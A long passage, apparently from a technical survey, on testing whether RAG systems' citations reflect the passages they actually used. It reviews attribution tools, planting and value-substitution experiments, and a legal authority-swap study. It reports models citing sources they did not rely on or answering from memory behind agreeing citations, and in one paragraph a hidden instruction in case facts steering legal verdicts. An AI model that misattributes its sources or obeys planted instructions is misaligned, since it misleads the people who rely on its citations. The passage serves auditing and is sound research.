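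If influence ranks were random, the top result would fall outside the top three of ten 70% of the time. The highest figures, for Llama and Qwen on PopQA, are slightly above that, so these ranks may contain little information about what the generators used. Overlap between passages may be one reason. In a PopQA example about the film *May*, the passages shown all come from the same Wikipedia article, so several could have supplied the same fact.

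Randl and colleagues found that a few passages influenced the generators and the rest had close to zero influence. Ranks among the rest are therefore mostly noise. When a generator relies on one passage and ignores nine, which of the nine come second and third is a matter of chance. The paper gives this as a reason not to compare the two components with a rank correlation, but the percentages in the table also depend on ranks.

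Their alignment metric, WARG, avoids most of this problem by sorting passages into used and unused:

1. Add up each passage's influence over the whole answer. Leave out negative totals and convert the rest to shares of 100%.
2. Count a passage as used if its share is more than 1.5 times an equal share. With ten passages, the cut-off is 15%.
3. Subtract the average retrieval score of the unused passages from that of the used ones.
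4. Divide by the largest difference possible for that number of used passages, and limit the result to between −1 and 1.

Suppose the retrieval scores in the housing case are 0.80 for P2, 0.75 for P1, 0.70 for P4, 0.60 for P5 and 0.50 for P3, and the generator used P2 and P4 equally. The scores of the used passages average 0.75 and those of the others average 0.617, a difference of 0.133. If the generator had used the two highest-scoring passages, P2 and P1, the difference would have been 0.175. WARG is therefore 0.133 / 0.175, or 0.76.

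To check the WARG metric, Randl and colleagues put five good passages before five random ones, then swapped the two groups. They treated earlier positions as higher ranks. Average WARG was between 0.40 and 0.76 with the good passages first, and between −0.49 and −0.15 with the random passages first. WARG separated the two arrangements more clearly than ordinary correlations did.

They also report that when an answer contained the right response, WARG was more than twice as likely to be high as low on PopQA, and more than four times as likely on QAMPARI. A statistical test found an association between WARG and correct answers on both datasets. But a reviewer can't tell from these ratios how often an answer with a high WARG is right, because that also depends on how many wrong answers score highly. If the housing retriever ranked P1 first and the generator took "21 days" from P1 alone, WARG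 would be a perfect 1 for a deadline that is no longer law. Randl and colleagues warn that untrained users may mistake a high WARG for evidence that an answer is true.

The generators had 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger models may use their context differently. The passages averaged roughly 50 to 90 words, while a section of a housing code can run to several pages. The tests also covered systems without a reranker, and the paper leaves other designs, including search agents, to later work.

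### Explanations that compare whole answers

Some tools compare the text of the answers instead of their probabilities. *RAG-Ex* (Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) describes one that works with both open and proprietary models. It splits the generator's input into sentences, removes one at a time, has the generator answer again, and measures how similar the new answer is to the original. The less similar the two answers are, the more important the removed sentence is. The interface colours the sentences by importance.

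RAG-Ex is one of the few such tools that its developers tested with people. Users marked the parts of the input they thought were important, and the tool's choices matched theirs with an F1 score of 76.9%. *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems* (Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports that users rated the tool's explanations 3.42 for completeness and 3.45 for correctness, compared with 3.98 and 4.04 for a method that uses the model's internal workings.

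These results show that the explanations looked sensible to users, who could not know what the generator had relied on. If a generator took the deadline from a leaflet while users expected it to use the amendment, an accurate explanation would lower the score. The team also found that models answered more accurately when the highlighted parts matched people's expectations, so an odd-looking explanation may be a useful warning even though it doesn't show what went wrong.

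In *RAGE Against the Machine*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2024) present RAGE, a tool that looks for the smallest set of passages whose removal changes the answer. It tries removing each passage alone, then each pair, and so on, and at each size it starts with the passages that seem most relevant. In the housing case, removing any one passage would probably leave "30 days" in place. RAGE would then try pairs and find that removing both P2 and P4 changes the answer, perhaps to the "21 days" in P1. A caseworker could understand the result without any numbers: "The answer stays the same unless both the amendment and the leaflet are missing."

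RAG-Ex would probably miss this if the office used it on whole passages. Removing either P2 or P4 alone leaves the answer at 30 days, so both would score close to zero.

RAGE also looks for the smallest change in the order of the passages that alters the answer. In one example, the generator correctly named Coco Gauff as the latest US Open women's champion, relying on the last document in the list. When the tool moved that document towards the middle, the generator named the previous year's champion, Iga Swiatek. The generator was Llama 2 7B, an old model by now, but a housing system makes the same mistake when it relies on a superseded rule instead of the current one. Deleting a passage also moves the later ones forward, so part of a removal score may come from the change in order. Rorseth and colleagues present RAGE as a demonstration and report no test with readers.

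The results also depend on how a tool compares answers. RAGE ignores capital letters and punctuation but otherwise requires identical text, so it detects a change from "30 days" to "21 days" but also counts "thirty days" as a different answer. By contrast, a tool that scores similarity by comparing vectors may treat a changed deadline as a minor edit.

### Explanations for graph-based retrieval

Some systems store their documents as a knowledge graph, in which nodes represent things such as people, places or rules, and edges represent the relationships between them. A housing graph might have an edge recording that the 2025 amendment replaces the older rule, which is easy to miss when the two appear in separate passages. Explanation tools can then remove nodes and edges instead of text.

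KGRAG-Ex, an early tool of this kind, removes nodes, edges or whole paths. In *XGRAG*, Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026) criticise it for having no way to test the quality of its explanations, and they propose and evaluate their own tool. XGRAG first merges nodes that name the same thing, such as "Dr. Watson" and "Watson". It then removes one node or edge at a time, generates a new answer, and scores the change as 1 minus the similarity between the new and original answers. It then divides every score by the highest one.

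On stories and trivia questions, XGRAG's choice of important nodes had an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for RAG-Ex when it removed single words. On the story of Goldilocks, merging the duplicates raised XGRAG's score from 0.41 to 0.71.

Li and colleagues set the correct answers for this test by labelling a node or edge as important if its text resembled the generator's answer. The F1 score therefore measures agreement with text similarity, not with human judgement or the effect of removing anything. A node labelled "30 days" would count as important evidence for the housing answer even if the generator had learned the number in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity measure may be biased and suggest using human annotations in future work.

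Dividing by the highest score can also mislead a reviewer, because the most important node always gets a 1, even if removing it barely changes the answer. RAG-E's shares have the same flaw because they always add up to 100%. In one case, a retriever found nothing useful for a question about the poem "And did those feet in ancient time", and the generator wrote that the documents didn't cover it but named William Blake anyway. The shares would still divide 100% of the influence among the irrelevant passages. Showing the total change next to the shares would let reviewers see when the passages had little effect, although a small total alone is weak evidence that the answer came from memory.

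### Duplicates, cost and closed models

Nematov and colleagues tested how well removal scores work for whole documents. For each of 100 questions from each of two datasets, they supplied ten documents: five that could help answer it, four on the same topic that could not, and one irrelevant. They compared methods that need less computation with exact Shapley values, checked whether the scores identified the documents whose removal harmed the answer most, and set up cases in which documents repeated or depended on each other. They conclude that the methods are promising, but that repetition and dependence between documents make the scores less accurate and harder to interpret.

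They also argue that Shapley values' mathematical guarantees generally fail for language models because documents interact. That seems too strong, since exact values add up to the total change however the documents interact, as they did for P2 and P4. The difficulty is that very different relationships between documents can produce the same total, and the values do not distinguish them.

Duplicates can also make an important document look unimportant. Suppose the probability of "30 days" is 0.10 when no passage gives the deadline and 0.70 when at least one does. If two passages give it, each has a Shapley value of 0.30. If six do, each has a Shapley value of 0.10 and a leave-one-out score of zero. The amendment's influence would then appear to fall by two-thirds because the office had loaded four more leaflets. RAG-E's cut-off can fail in the same way. If four of five passages shared the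 influence equally, each would have 25%, below the cut-off of 30%, and the tool would count none of them as used. The office could avoid this by grouping passages that give the same deadline and removing each group together.

*MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among the sources behind a search engine's answers and handles overlap between them with little calculation. It scores once how well each source supports each key point of the answer, values a group of sources by its best score on each point, and computes exact Shapley values from those scores. If P2 scored 1.0 for "30 days" and the leaflet 0.8, P2 would get 0.6 of the credit and the leaflet 0.4. This may be a fair way to reward publishers, but the scores measure support rather than influence, so they would be the same if the generator had never received the leaflet.

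Randl and colleagues timed five methods of scoring passages on ten questions with ten passages each. Generating an answer and scoring the passages took 27 to 32 seconds on average with each method. A caseworker might wait that long for a disputed answer, but not for every answer. Methods that generate a new answer after each removal can require more computation. XGRAG has to rerun its system for every node or edge it tests, and its developers chose a retrieval system that needs fewer than 100 tokens per search because a better-known alternative uses about 610,000.

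*AttriBoT* reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out in several ways, including using a smaller model in place of the generator. The smaller the model, the less closely its scores matched the generator's.

Most of these calculations require the probability of a given answer, which the provider of a closed model may not disclose. An office that uses such a model could have a second, open model score the answer, but that would measure the passages' influence on the second model. It could also compare the text of the answers, as RAG-Ex does, or estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times.

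Repeating the question for each set of passages can quickly add up to hundreds of runs. With 100 runs per set, the margin of error on P2's leave-one-out score of 0.10 would be about ±0.13, so the auditor could not tell the score from zero. About 400 runs per set would reduce the margin to ±0.07. The Shapley value of 0.30 would be clearly above zero with 100 runs for each of the four sets, which means generating 400 answers to explain one deadline.

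## Experiments that edit the sources and watch the answer

If the generator memorized the appeal deadline in training, it may still assign "30 days" a high probability no matter which passages an auditor removes. The auditor can sometimes learn more by editing the passages instead, so that the generator has to choose between two deadlines or two citations.

### Two ways to edit the housing passages

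Planting tests whether the system cites a passage just because it shares words with the answer. The auditor copies some words from the invented answer, such as "30 days to appeal", to the end of P5, the unrelated passage, and runs the question again. P2, the amendment that gives the deadline, stays in the context. If the system now replies "A tenant has 30 days to appeal a rent increase [5]", it has cited P5 because of the copied words, not because P5 states the rule.

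In value substitution, the auditor changes 30 to 45 in every passage that gives the current deadline and runs the question again. If the generator writes 45, it took the number from the passages. If it still writes 30, the number probably came from its parametric memory, because no passage contains it any more. If it writes 21, the deadline in the superseded rule, or gives both 30 and 45, the test is inconclusive.

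The leaflet also gives 30 days, so the auditor has to change the number to 45 in both documents and can't tell which one supplied the answer. Using different numbers, say 45 and 60, would show which one did, but the passages would contradict each other, and the generator might handle conflicting passages differently from ones that agree.

The auditor supplies the same passages each time, apart from the edit, so the retriever cannot affect the result. *FIDES* (2026), a paper on conflicts between retrieved text and memory, tests models on edited passages for this reason. The edit should also be small. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that some earlier tests rewrote whole passages, which can move the evidence or change sentence structure.

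Asking the generator where it found the deadline would be quicker, but *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), which studies how models produce such reports, does not claim that the reports are reliable.

### The first planting experiment

Wallat and colleagues introduced the planting test for citations. They had Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, answer questions from Natural Questions using Wikipedia passages. They then took a cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens long ("emperor penguin" is typical), and added it to the end of a different document. There is no good reason for a model to cite a document that contains those two words but no facts about the bird, so they treated such a citation as a sign of post-rationalization.

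| Where they planted the statement | Questions | How often the model cited that document |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The 12% is 116 cases out of 936, not out of 1,344, because the model repeated the original statement in only 63% to 70% of the reruns. When it didn't repeat the statement, there was no citation to compare.

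The planted words were the same kind of fragment in all three conditions, so the gap between 12% and 57% suggests that they affected citations mainly when the document was already on the right topic. Van Dort and Heuss later found that whether one small model cited a document depended largely on matching names in the question and the document, which may explain the gap.

Command R+ can also attach several citations to one statement, so it could cite the planted document alongside the correct one, as if the housing answer had ended in "[2][5]". That would count as a failure in this test, though a less serious one than dropping P2.

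### Running the test without the planted words

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the context.

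Their version is stricter in one respect, because the instructions allowed exactly one citation per sentence. To cite the planted passage, the model had to drop the one it had cited before. They also chose the words by a fixed rule, taking whichever four consecutive words in the sentence had the most characters. In the housing answer, that rule would select "appeal a rent increase", which leaves out the deadline.

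Their main addition was a control. Some models might cite the edited passage anyway, so Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the rate without the planted words from the rate with them:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

The table gives the results for the base model on Natural Questions.

| Where they planted the words | What they counted | With the words | Without them | Effect, in points |
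|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passage the answer had not cited | Citation on the same claim | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 |
| Passage from an unrelated question | Citation on the same claim | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 |
| Passage already cited for another sentence | Citation anywhere in the answer | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |
| Passage already cited for another sentence | Citation on the same claim | 13.0% | 0% | +13.0 |

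For the first row, they could work out the control result without running the model. Removing the four added words restores the original context exactly, and the model always picked its most probable next token, so it would have repeated its original answer. That answer did not cite the passage for this claim, because they chose only passages that it had not cited for the claim. The unrelated passages needed a new run, because swapping one in changes the context even before any planting. Across all models and question sets, the models cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 control runs.

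The third row shows why raw rates are unreliable. The researchers planted words in a passage they had selected because the answer already cited it. The model cited that passage in every control run and in 84% of the runs with planted words, so the planted words made it a little less likely to cite the passage. A researcher who counted any citation to the passage, without comparing the control runs, might report rampant post-rationalization.

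This objection does not necessarily invalidate the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for documents cited elsewhere, because they looked for citations attached to the same statement, as in the last row, where an effect remains. But without a control, we can't tell how much of the 55% was caused by the planting. The 57% has a similar problem unless Command R+ would have given exactly the same answer when shown the same context twice.

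### What a moved citation means

In the main version of the test, which used retrieved passages that the answer had not cited, the base model's rates were 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't say which of those differences explains the low rate, and they advise against quoting a figure from one dataset as a property of the model. An office that read 2.9% in a supplier's brochure would not know whether to expect 2.9% or 14.8% on its own rules.

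A moved citation may also have an innocent explanation, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. The model had to answer only from the numbered passages, and after planting, the passage it cites does contain the words. If an auditor added the full sentence "A tenant has 30 days to appeal a rent increase" to P5, a citation to P5 would be supported, and a caseworker would have little reason to count it as an error. This explanation is weaker when the planted fragment does not state the answer. Checking a sample of moved citations by hand would show how often each explanation fits, but the paper does not do this. The planted words also always come at the end of a passage, so a tendency to cite text in that position could explain part of the effect.

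### Whether training search agents changes their citations

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers also improves citations. They gave three search agents, all trained from the same base model, the same five passages instead of letting them search.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
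| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ measurably from the base model on any of the four sets. R-Search scored higher than the base model on all four, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8).

The paper calls this a bounded null result. The samples were large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points, so a larger improvement would probably have shown up. But seven points is half of the base model's rate on Natural Questions. Search-R1's interval on that dataset runs from an improvement of 6.9 points to a deterioration of 4.2, so the data do not rule out that training nearly halved the rate. The RAGTruth results are more informative, because every interval rules out an improvement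 of one point or more.

The result is still plausible because the reward depended on the final answer and, for R-Search, on steps in the search, so agents weren't penalized for citing the wrong passage. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since the agents also had training on search data that the base model lacked. It doesn't test the agents working as designed either. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

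### Changing a value throughout the passages

Abbas and colleagues used value substitution to measure how often a model's answer comes from memory. They took 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions, gave the model five passages for each, and looked for a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. An answer with the false number counted as coming from the passages, and an answer with the original number counted as coming from memory. They discarded the 19% to 24% of cases in which the model gave neither number, or gave both and the test could not classify the answer.

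| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models attached citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages. A reviewer can therefore learn almost nothing from the presence of a citation about whether a claim came from memory or the passages. In these tests, the citations on claims from memory were also wrong, because the edit had removed the original number from every passage.

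Within the Qwen family, the rate tended to rise with model size, but Llama's rate was nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. None of the models has more than 15 billion parameters, so the table is a poor basis for estimating the rate of a large commercial system.

The rates also depend heavily on how far the researchers moved a date.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
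|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model has good reason to disregard a passage that dates the first iPhone to 1967. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test is better described as measuring resistance to contradicting evidence than as measuring where answers come from in general. An auditor would get a more useful result by changing the appeal deadline to 45 days than to 4,500, since a generator might reasonably reject the second number.

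The largest Qwen model's answers often included objections to the edited passages. Its answer about when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired gave the planted year, 2029, but included a note that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. About a quarter of the model's records contained the planted value, the original value and an objection to the source. The main figures count these answers as coming from the passages, and excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Reviewers would probably welcome such objections however the answers are classified.

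Three annotators judged 120 answers from the same model without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority verdict matched the label 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the annotators attributed the answer to memory while the label attributed it to the passages, so by their judgment the test undercounts answers that came from memory.

An earlier version of the test had the opposite problem because it changed the text of each passage but not the title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029, and a model that answered 2016 might have read it in the title. Editing the titles too, and dropping cases where the question contained the number, cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. A housing office could make the same mistake by changing the deadline in the text of a document titled "30-day appeal rule" but not in the title.

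Including four worked examples in the instructions, instead of none, also raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 5.4% to 12.6%. Changing the number of passages from one to ten made no clear difference.

### Looking for memory claims without editing anything

Value substitution requires a new answer for every claim, so Abbas and colleagues tested whether methods that need less computation could identify which claims came from memory. Each method scores each claim, and a good method gives higher scores to those from memory.

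The comparison uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen memory claim scores higher than a randomly chosen passage claim, with ties counting as half. Suppose two memory claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three passage claims score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The memory claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A method that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

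| What the method compares | Average AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| The model's predictions at the disputed number, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| The same contrast over a whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| The answer's probability with different passages removed or kept | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| The claim and the passages, using an entailment checker | 0.51 |

The best method runs the answer through the model twice, once with the passages and once without, and measures how much the passages change the model's uncertainty at the disputed number. If the model was already confident of "30" without the passages, adding them makes little difference, which suggests the number came from the model's memory. The difference is harder to detect when measured over a whole sentence, because the other words dilute it.

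Removal scores did poorly because a number can stay probable after a passage is removed, whether the model got it from another passage or from memory. ContextCite, tested on one model with 64 removals per claim, scored 0.51.

Entailment checkers were no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. Their argument is good for ordinary answers, where the cited passage supports the claim.

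It does not fully explain their result, though. They also ran the checker on the edited passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited. None of these passages contained the number in the memory claim. For the Seljuk Empire, for example, the edited passages gave 1866, but the model still wrote 1037. A careful reader would have caught the mismatch, but the checker gave the memory claims slightly higher support scores on average than the claims that did come from the passages. Three other checkers did no better overall. The checkers seem to miss a changed number when the topic matches.

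The figure of 0.79 is also optimistic for everyday use because the researchers knew which number they had edited. A working system would have to examine every number in the answer. When the researchers did this with Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

### Why Abbas and colleagues reject automatic flagging

An operator might still want to put a warning beside claims with high scores. But only a small minority of claims come from memory. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims do, and a detector flags 60% of those and 15% of the rest. It will flag 48 memory claims and 138 others, so only about 26% of its warnings will be right.

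Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *c* be the cost of missing a memory claim, compared with a cost of 1 for a false warning, and let *p* be the share of warnings that are right. An average warning then saves *c* × *p* and costs 1 − *p*, so warnings are worth giving only when

p > 1 / (1 + c)

If both mistakes are equally bad, warnings do more good than harm only when more than half of them are right. Abbas and colleagues found that at most 45% were right for any model on ASQA, so every set of warnings did more harm than good by this measure.

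Treating both kinds of error as equally bad may be wrong for a housing office. A false warning makes a caseworker spend a minute checking a sound citation, while a missed memory claim could give a tenant an old deadline. If a miss is three times as bad as a false warning, only a quarter of the warnings need to be right to be worthwhile. Even then, the best policy reduced the total harm from errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B and by 7% or less for the other five models. If a miss is five times as bad, the largest reduction was 46%, again for Qwen2.5-14B, but the system had to flag 35% of claims to achieve it, and caseworkers who see that many warnings may well stop reading them.

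The more basic difficulty is that the score reflects whether the model could recall the answer, not whether it answered from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 of the claims that could be assessed. When the passages gave a different number, it still followed them in 191 of those cases. A detector that treats the ability to recall an answer as a sign that the model used its memory will therefore raise many false alarms.

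### Swapping the authority in a legal question

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, applied a similar idea to legal reasoning. They gave seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the facts of a case and told them to name the legal authority they were relying on, then give a verdict. Then they kept the facts and changed the authority. The experiment had no retriever, so it tests whether a verdict depends on a named source, not how a working legal search tool performs.

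In one illustration, prison staff have read a detainee's private medical letters. The model must decide in one prompt whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and in the other whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits torture. A model that applies the article named in the prompt should find a violation of Article 8 but probably not of Article 3.

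The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and the task. When the authority changed, their verdicts changed much less consistently, at rates of 30.0% to 76.7% on human rights cases and US Supreme Court cases, and 43.3% to 50.0% on clauses in confidentiality agreements.

An unchanged verdict can be correct, because the facts may violate both articles or neither. The most useful results therefore come from cases where the correct verdict differs between the two articles. In those human rights cases, five models changed only 21.4% to 53.3% of their verdicts, while a model that always applied the right article would have changed all of them.

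In a fourth task, CaseHOLD, a model chooses which of five legal holdings fits an excerpt from a court decision. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the precedent in the excerpt with "Doe v. Roe", and the models changed their choice 0% to 21.7% of the time. An unchanged choice is weak evidence of a fault, since the rest of the excerpt may have been enough to find the answer. Similarly, if an auditor renamed the 2025 amendment "Document X" but left its text alone, a good generator would still write 30 days.

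Some verdicts may also have changed for reasons that had little to do with the law. Rewording the human rights question without changing its meaning changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. The two Qwen models changed their verdicts more often when given a placeholder article with no legal standing than when given a real alternative. Each result rests on about 30 cases per model, and many of the margins of error are at least 20 points wide, so the results can't reliably rank the models.

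The same study hid an instruction in the facts telling the models to find a violation. The models did so in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, which the paper presents as its main evidence that such reasoning is easy to manipulate. But they often found a violation without the instruction too, and adding it changed only 18.5% to 41.4% of their verdicts. The second range is a better guide to the instruction's effect, for the same reason that Khan and Bhuyan needed a control, although verdicts that were already "violation" could not change in the instructed direction.

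### What each percentage counts

These experiments have produced rates from 0% to over 75%, but the rates are not estimates of the same quantity.

| Experiment | What counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting, Command R+ | The model cites the planted document for the statement | Reruns that repeat the statement | 12% to 57% |
| Planting, Qwen2.5-7B base model | The citation moves to a retrieved passage the answer had not cited | Cited sentences tested | 2.9% to 14.8% |
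| Value substitution, six models | The answer keeps the original number | Answers the test could classify | 1.2% to 15.7% |
| Authority swap, seven models | The verdict or chosen holding changes | Cases that could be compared | 0% to 76.7% |

A high figure is a bad sign in the first three rows. In the last row, it usually means that the verdict depended more on the authority, as a lawyer would want. The first two rows concern where the citation went and the third where the number came from, and a generator can do well on one and badly on the other.

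None of the figures measures how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. A generator might read the deadline in P2 and cite P2 faithfully, yet fail the planting test by moving its citation to P5 after an auditor plants the words there. Another might answer "30 days" from memory and cite P2 because it agrees, which is unfaithful, yet pass the test by ignoring the planted words. To estimate the rate of unfaithful ordinary citations from the planting rate, researchers would need to know how often each of these happens.

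The papers do not always make this distinction. Wallat and colleagues state in their abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure as a finding about "current attributed RAG systems". That figure comes from one model, in the condition that moved the most citations. Khan and Bhuyan write that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions, but they measured how often a citation moved after they tampered with a passage.

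Value substitution has a related limit. A generator that relies on memory when the passages agree with it may follow the passages when they all give a different number. If it writes 45 after the edit, the auditor learns that the passages can override its memory, but not whether the original 30 came from P2.

That is enough for an auditor who wants to know whether updating the index will update the advice. The housing office could copy a few dozen rules, change each deadline by a plausible amount, and count how often the new deadline appears in the answers. If the answers keep giving the old deadline, the office has a problem to fix before the next amendment, even if the citations had looked correct.

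## Measurements inside the model

Someone with the generator's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can directly examine how it produced the original "30 days", which editing the passages cannot settle. The weights of open models such as Llama are public.

On five of the six models Abbas and colleagues tested, the probability a model gave to the disputed number while the passages were present did not indicate whether the number came from memory. They did not test any method that uses attention or activations, and they acknowledge that such methods could pick up information that the probabilities lack.

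### What the weights make visible

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for the token, called its hidden state, and each layer adds to that state twice:

new state = old state + attention update + feed-forward update

The states and updates are activations, the values the model calculates for a particular input. They carry information from layer to layer. The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. Just before the generator writes the deadline in the invented housing answer, for example, one head might put most of its weight on the number in P2, the amendment. The feed-forward update uses only the token's own state. Researchers often treat the feed-forward layers as where a model stores facts from training.

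The weights also make it possible to calculate gradients, the measure of sensitivity that RAG-E applied to retrievers.

### Why high attention does not establish influence

A caseworker could easily misread a display that colours each passage by the attention it received. An attention weight determines how much a head takes from a token, but the effect also depends on the vector it takes. Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its weight on P2 and 0.1 on the leaflet, P4. If the vector from P2 has a length of 0.1 and the one from P4 has a length of 2, P2 contributes 0.07 to the update and P4 contributes 0.20.

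Later layers may also lose the information. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied answers that were wrong even though the retrieved text was accurate. They concluded that these errors came mainly from the model losing information that its attention heads had attended to, and less from the heads not attending to the right text.

Some attention has little to do with the content of any passage. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) explains that models use the first token of the input as an "attention sink", which seems to help them combine information over long texts. Attention to the leaflet (P4) can also pass on information from the amendment (P2) if P2 comes earlier in the context, because the hidden states of P4's words may already contain information from P2.

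Even if a head copies "30" from P2, the generator might have written the same number without it, using P4 or its parametric memory. Establishing influence requires changing part of the input or the calculation and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Tracing an answer with MIRAGE

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present MIRAGE, which looks first for the words in an answer that depend on the passages and then for the words in the passages that they depend on:

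1. Run the finished answer through the model with the passages and again without them, and measure how far the predictions shift at each answer token.
2. Keep the tokens with unusually large shifts. The default cut-off is one standard deviation above the average.
3. For each of these tokens, find what the model would have written there without the passages. In the housing answer, this might be "21" in place of "30".
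4. Use gradients to score each word in the passages by how strongly it affects the gap between the probabilities of "30" and "21".
5. Keep the highest-scoring words, for example the top 5%, and cite the passages that contain them.

The shift in step 1 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up the following over every possible next token:

shift = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here *p* is the token's probability with the passages and *q* its probability without them. Suppose "30" has a probability of 0.90 with the passages and 0.30 without them, and "21" has the remaining probability in each case. The shift is 0.79. If the generator had learned the deadline in training, so that "30" had a probability of 0.85 without the passages, the shift would be only 0.01. MIRAGE would then probably leave "30 days" without a citation, even though P2 supports it.

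The scores in step 4 have no plus or minus sign. A small change to the "21" in P1, the superseded rule, could affect the gap as much as a change to the "30" in P2. MIRAGE might therefore cite P1 for "30 days" because P1 gives a competing answer.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgements on 1,144 examples in five languages. Agreement averaged 83.4% with the default cut-off and 86.7% when they used 142 annotated examples to choose the cut-off. A large entailment checker scored 84.2% after they translated everything into English. But the annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, so these figures don't show whether MIRAGE found the documents that influenced the answer.

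An example from Qi and colleagues shows the difference between supporting a claim and influencing it. A model wrote that people can prevent false alarms by entering a code on a keypad. According to one document, entering the code would stop a siren that had already gone off. The model cited this document and an entailment checker accepted the citation, but MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document does not support the claim. But the wording is so close that the model may well have misread the document, in which case a method for finding influences should have identified it.

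The RAG-E comparison came closer to testing influence. MIRAGE scored lowest in it, although the test put it at a disadvantage. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li et al. (2026) describe a newer method that removes one sentence at a time and measures how far the model's predictions shift, without using gradients. They report better accuracy with less computation than earlier methods, and also identify attention heads and feed-forward layers involved in using the context.

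### Separating copied text from stored knowledge

ReDeEP tries to measure copying and recall separately. Sun and colleagues developed it on Llama-2-7B, using RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked statements that the supplied text contradicted or did not support. They calculated two scores for each answer token:

- The context score covers one attention head. It takes the 10% of context tokens that received the most attention, averages their final hidden states, and measures how similar the result is to the answer token's own final state.
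- The stored-knowledge score covers one feed-forward layer. It converts the hidden states before and after the layer into predictions of the next word and measures how much the layer changed the prediction.

For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the average context score was higher in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. Stored-knowledge scores in the later layers were higher in hallucinated answers. ReDeEP therefore adds up the stored-knowledge scores, subtracts the context scores, and treats a high result as a warning that the answer may be hallucinated.

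Sun and colleagues also intervened in the model by adding noise to the attention of heads that tend to copy text and, separately, amplifying the later feed-forward layers. Both changes affected the probability of truthful answers more than similar changes to other heads and layers did. This is good evidence that these components matter, but it doesn't establish that the two scores measure what their names suggest. *LUMINA* (2025) objects that the work on such scores showed that they correlate with hallucination but didn't check whether they reflect the use of context and memory. The same question applies to *InterpDetect* (2025), a later detector that builds on both scores.

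### What the detectors had learned to detect

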